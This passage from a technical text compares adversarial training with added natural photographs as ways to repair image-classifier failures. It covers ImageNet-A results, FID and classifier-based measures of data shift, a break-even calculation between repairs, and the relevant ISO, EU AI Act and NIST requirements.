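Natural failures need checking too. For the dragonfly pictures in ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs. A filter left 8,925 that the networks got wrong, and a program cut these to a varied shortlist of 1,452. People then chose 80 in which the insect was clearly visible. The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, so 90% is a more realistic target for a repair than 100%.

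### Measuring the shift in the training data

Test scores don't show how far a repair has moved the training distribution. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, estimates this from features that a pretrained network computes for each image. With means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ for the old and new images,

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

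where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Hendrycks and colleagues report an FID of 0.99 between two ordinary parts of ImageNet and 50.40 between ImageNet-A and ordinary ImageNet images.

FID can miss a small but important group. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a repair adds images of half-hidden cars, with a mean of 3 on that feature, until they make up 1% of the data. The FID between the old data and the mixture is about 0.003. Shifting the feature by a tenth of a standard deviation in every image, perhaps through a slight change in brightness, gives a larger FID of 0.01. The engineer should therefore also compare the added images alone with the originals. This takes a lot of images because FID normally uses 2,048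 features. The 160 images that HUDD picked for the eye-closure network would be far too few.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the old images from the added ones, using equal numbers of each. If its accuracy on held-out images is no better than 50%, it has found no difference. An accuracy of 75% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.5, half the maximum.

A high score may not reflect a difference that matters, since the classifier may only have learned to recognise a camera or the faint changes made by an attack. Added data with a low score may still be harmful. Both measures ignore labels, so neither would change if every added cyclist were labelled "post". The altered images keep changing during adversarial training, so the engineer has to measure them at several points in the run.

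### Both repairs on the same failures

There may be no published study that repairs copies of one failing network, some with adversarial training and some with added photographs, and tests them on the same held-out failures. You et al. left out adversarial training, and Moayeri et al. didn't add photographs. For language models, the tests of Distributional Adversarial Training come closer, but they use generated prompts.

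Hendrycks and colleagues provide the closest comparison for images. They tested several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-A:

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet training | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | 1.68% |
| AugMix | 3.8% |
| CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another | 7.3% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, with about 14 million images | 11.41% |

Of the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A, an adversarially trained network classified about 126 correctly, an ordinarily trained one 163, and one pretrained on more photographs 856. This is evidence for using natural images to repair failures on natural images. But Hendrycks and colleagues compared separately trained networks, not different repairs of the same network, and the extra data was about ten times the size of the original training set, far more than most people repairing a network could collect.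 The adversarially trained network was also trained with the fast one-step method. The result doesn't extend to every form of adversarial training, since AdvProp raised accuracy on ImageNet-A.

The kind of training photograph matters as well as the number. Pretraining on Places365, a large collection of scenes, gave an accuracy of only 1.56%, and fine-tuning on ImageNet-A gave no clear gain. Changing the network design helped more than any of these, and one variant of ResNet-50 reached 14.59%.

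The gain can be much larger with far more data. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports 10.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A for a network trained on ImageNet and 61.0% for the largest of a group trained on Instagram photographs. The two networks also differ in size, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the photographs.

Based on these comparisons, natural images are the better first choice for repairing natural failures. The comparisons don't show how a few hundred well-chosen photographs would compare with adversarial training that used the same resources.

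### A break-even calculation

Once the tests have given error rates for two repairs, the choice depends on what the network will face in use. The following numbers are invented. Repair A gets 4% of clean inputs and 90% of attacked inputs wrong. Repair B gets 12% and 45% wrong. If a share $p$ of inputs comes from an attacker, the total error rates are

$$A: \; 0.04(1-p) + 0.90p \qquad\qquad B: \; 0.12(1-p) + 0.45p$$

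With 5% of inputs attacked, A makes about 83 errors per 1,000 inputs and B about 137. With 30% attacked, A makes 298 and B makes 219. If $p$ is the share of inputs attacked, the error rates are equal when $0.08(1-p) = 0.45p$, which gives $p = 0.08/0.53$, or about 15%. Above that share, B makes fewer errors.

Errors rarely do equal harm. If an error on an attacked input does $h$ times as much harm as an error on a clean one, the break-even share is

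$$p^* = \frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.45h}$$

| Harm of an attacked error, relative to a clean one | Attacked share above which B is better |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.18% |

For a photo-sorting app, an attack may do so little harm that A is the obvious choice. For a system that checks passports, B could be better even if only one input in 500 comes from an attacker.

The result is only as accurate as the error rates. If an adapted attack raises B's error on attacked inputs from 45% to 80%, the break-even share with equal harm rises from 15% to 44%. Attackers may also attack more often once they see that attacks work, so $p$ can depend on which repair the engineer chooses.

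The same calculation works for natural failures, with the rare kind of image replacing the attacked inputs. If half-hidden cars make up one image in 500 and the two repairs have the same error rates as above, B is the better choice only if misreading a half-hidden car does at least about 89 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

### What safety and security rules require

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, and requires safety analyses that trace possible hazards back to their causes. But a network that misreads a half-hidden cyclist may have no fault in this sense, since its software and hardware can be working as designed.

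ISO 21448 (2022) addresses failures like this, where a function works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Developers have to identify the function's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, then test it in known and unknown scenarios. A root-cause cluster such as "cyclists half hidden by parked vans" is a good way to describe such a weakness and its trigger, once an intervention has confirmed the cause. Adversarial training alone doesn't supply such a description. The standard doesn't cover attacks on a car's security.

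ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the approach of both standards to AI in road vehicles. It gives guidance on datasets, testing, monitoring in use and safety analysis, which includes finding the causes of unsafe outputs. For all three standards, describing the conditions that lead to failure is probably more useful than describing individual neurons.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy and doesn't require an explanation of why a network failed. Under Article 20, however, providers must investigate the causes if they learn that their system presents a risk. Cars fall mainly under separate EU rules on vehicle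 approval, so these articles don't apply to them directly.

The US standards institute NIST published its current report on adversarial machine learning in 2025. The report classifies attacks and defences and is not binding. It lists adversarial training among the more promising defences against altered inputs but warns that the method can lower accuracy on unaltered ones. It doesn't require an explanation of the cause.
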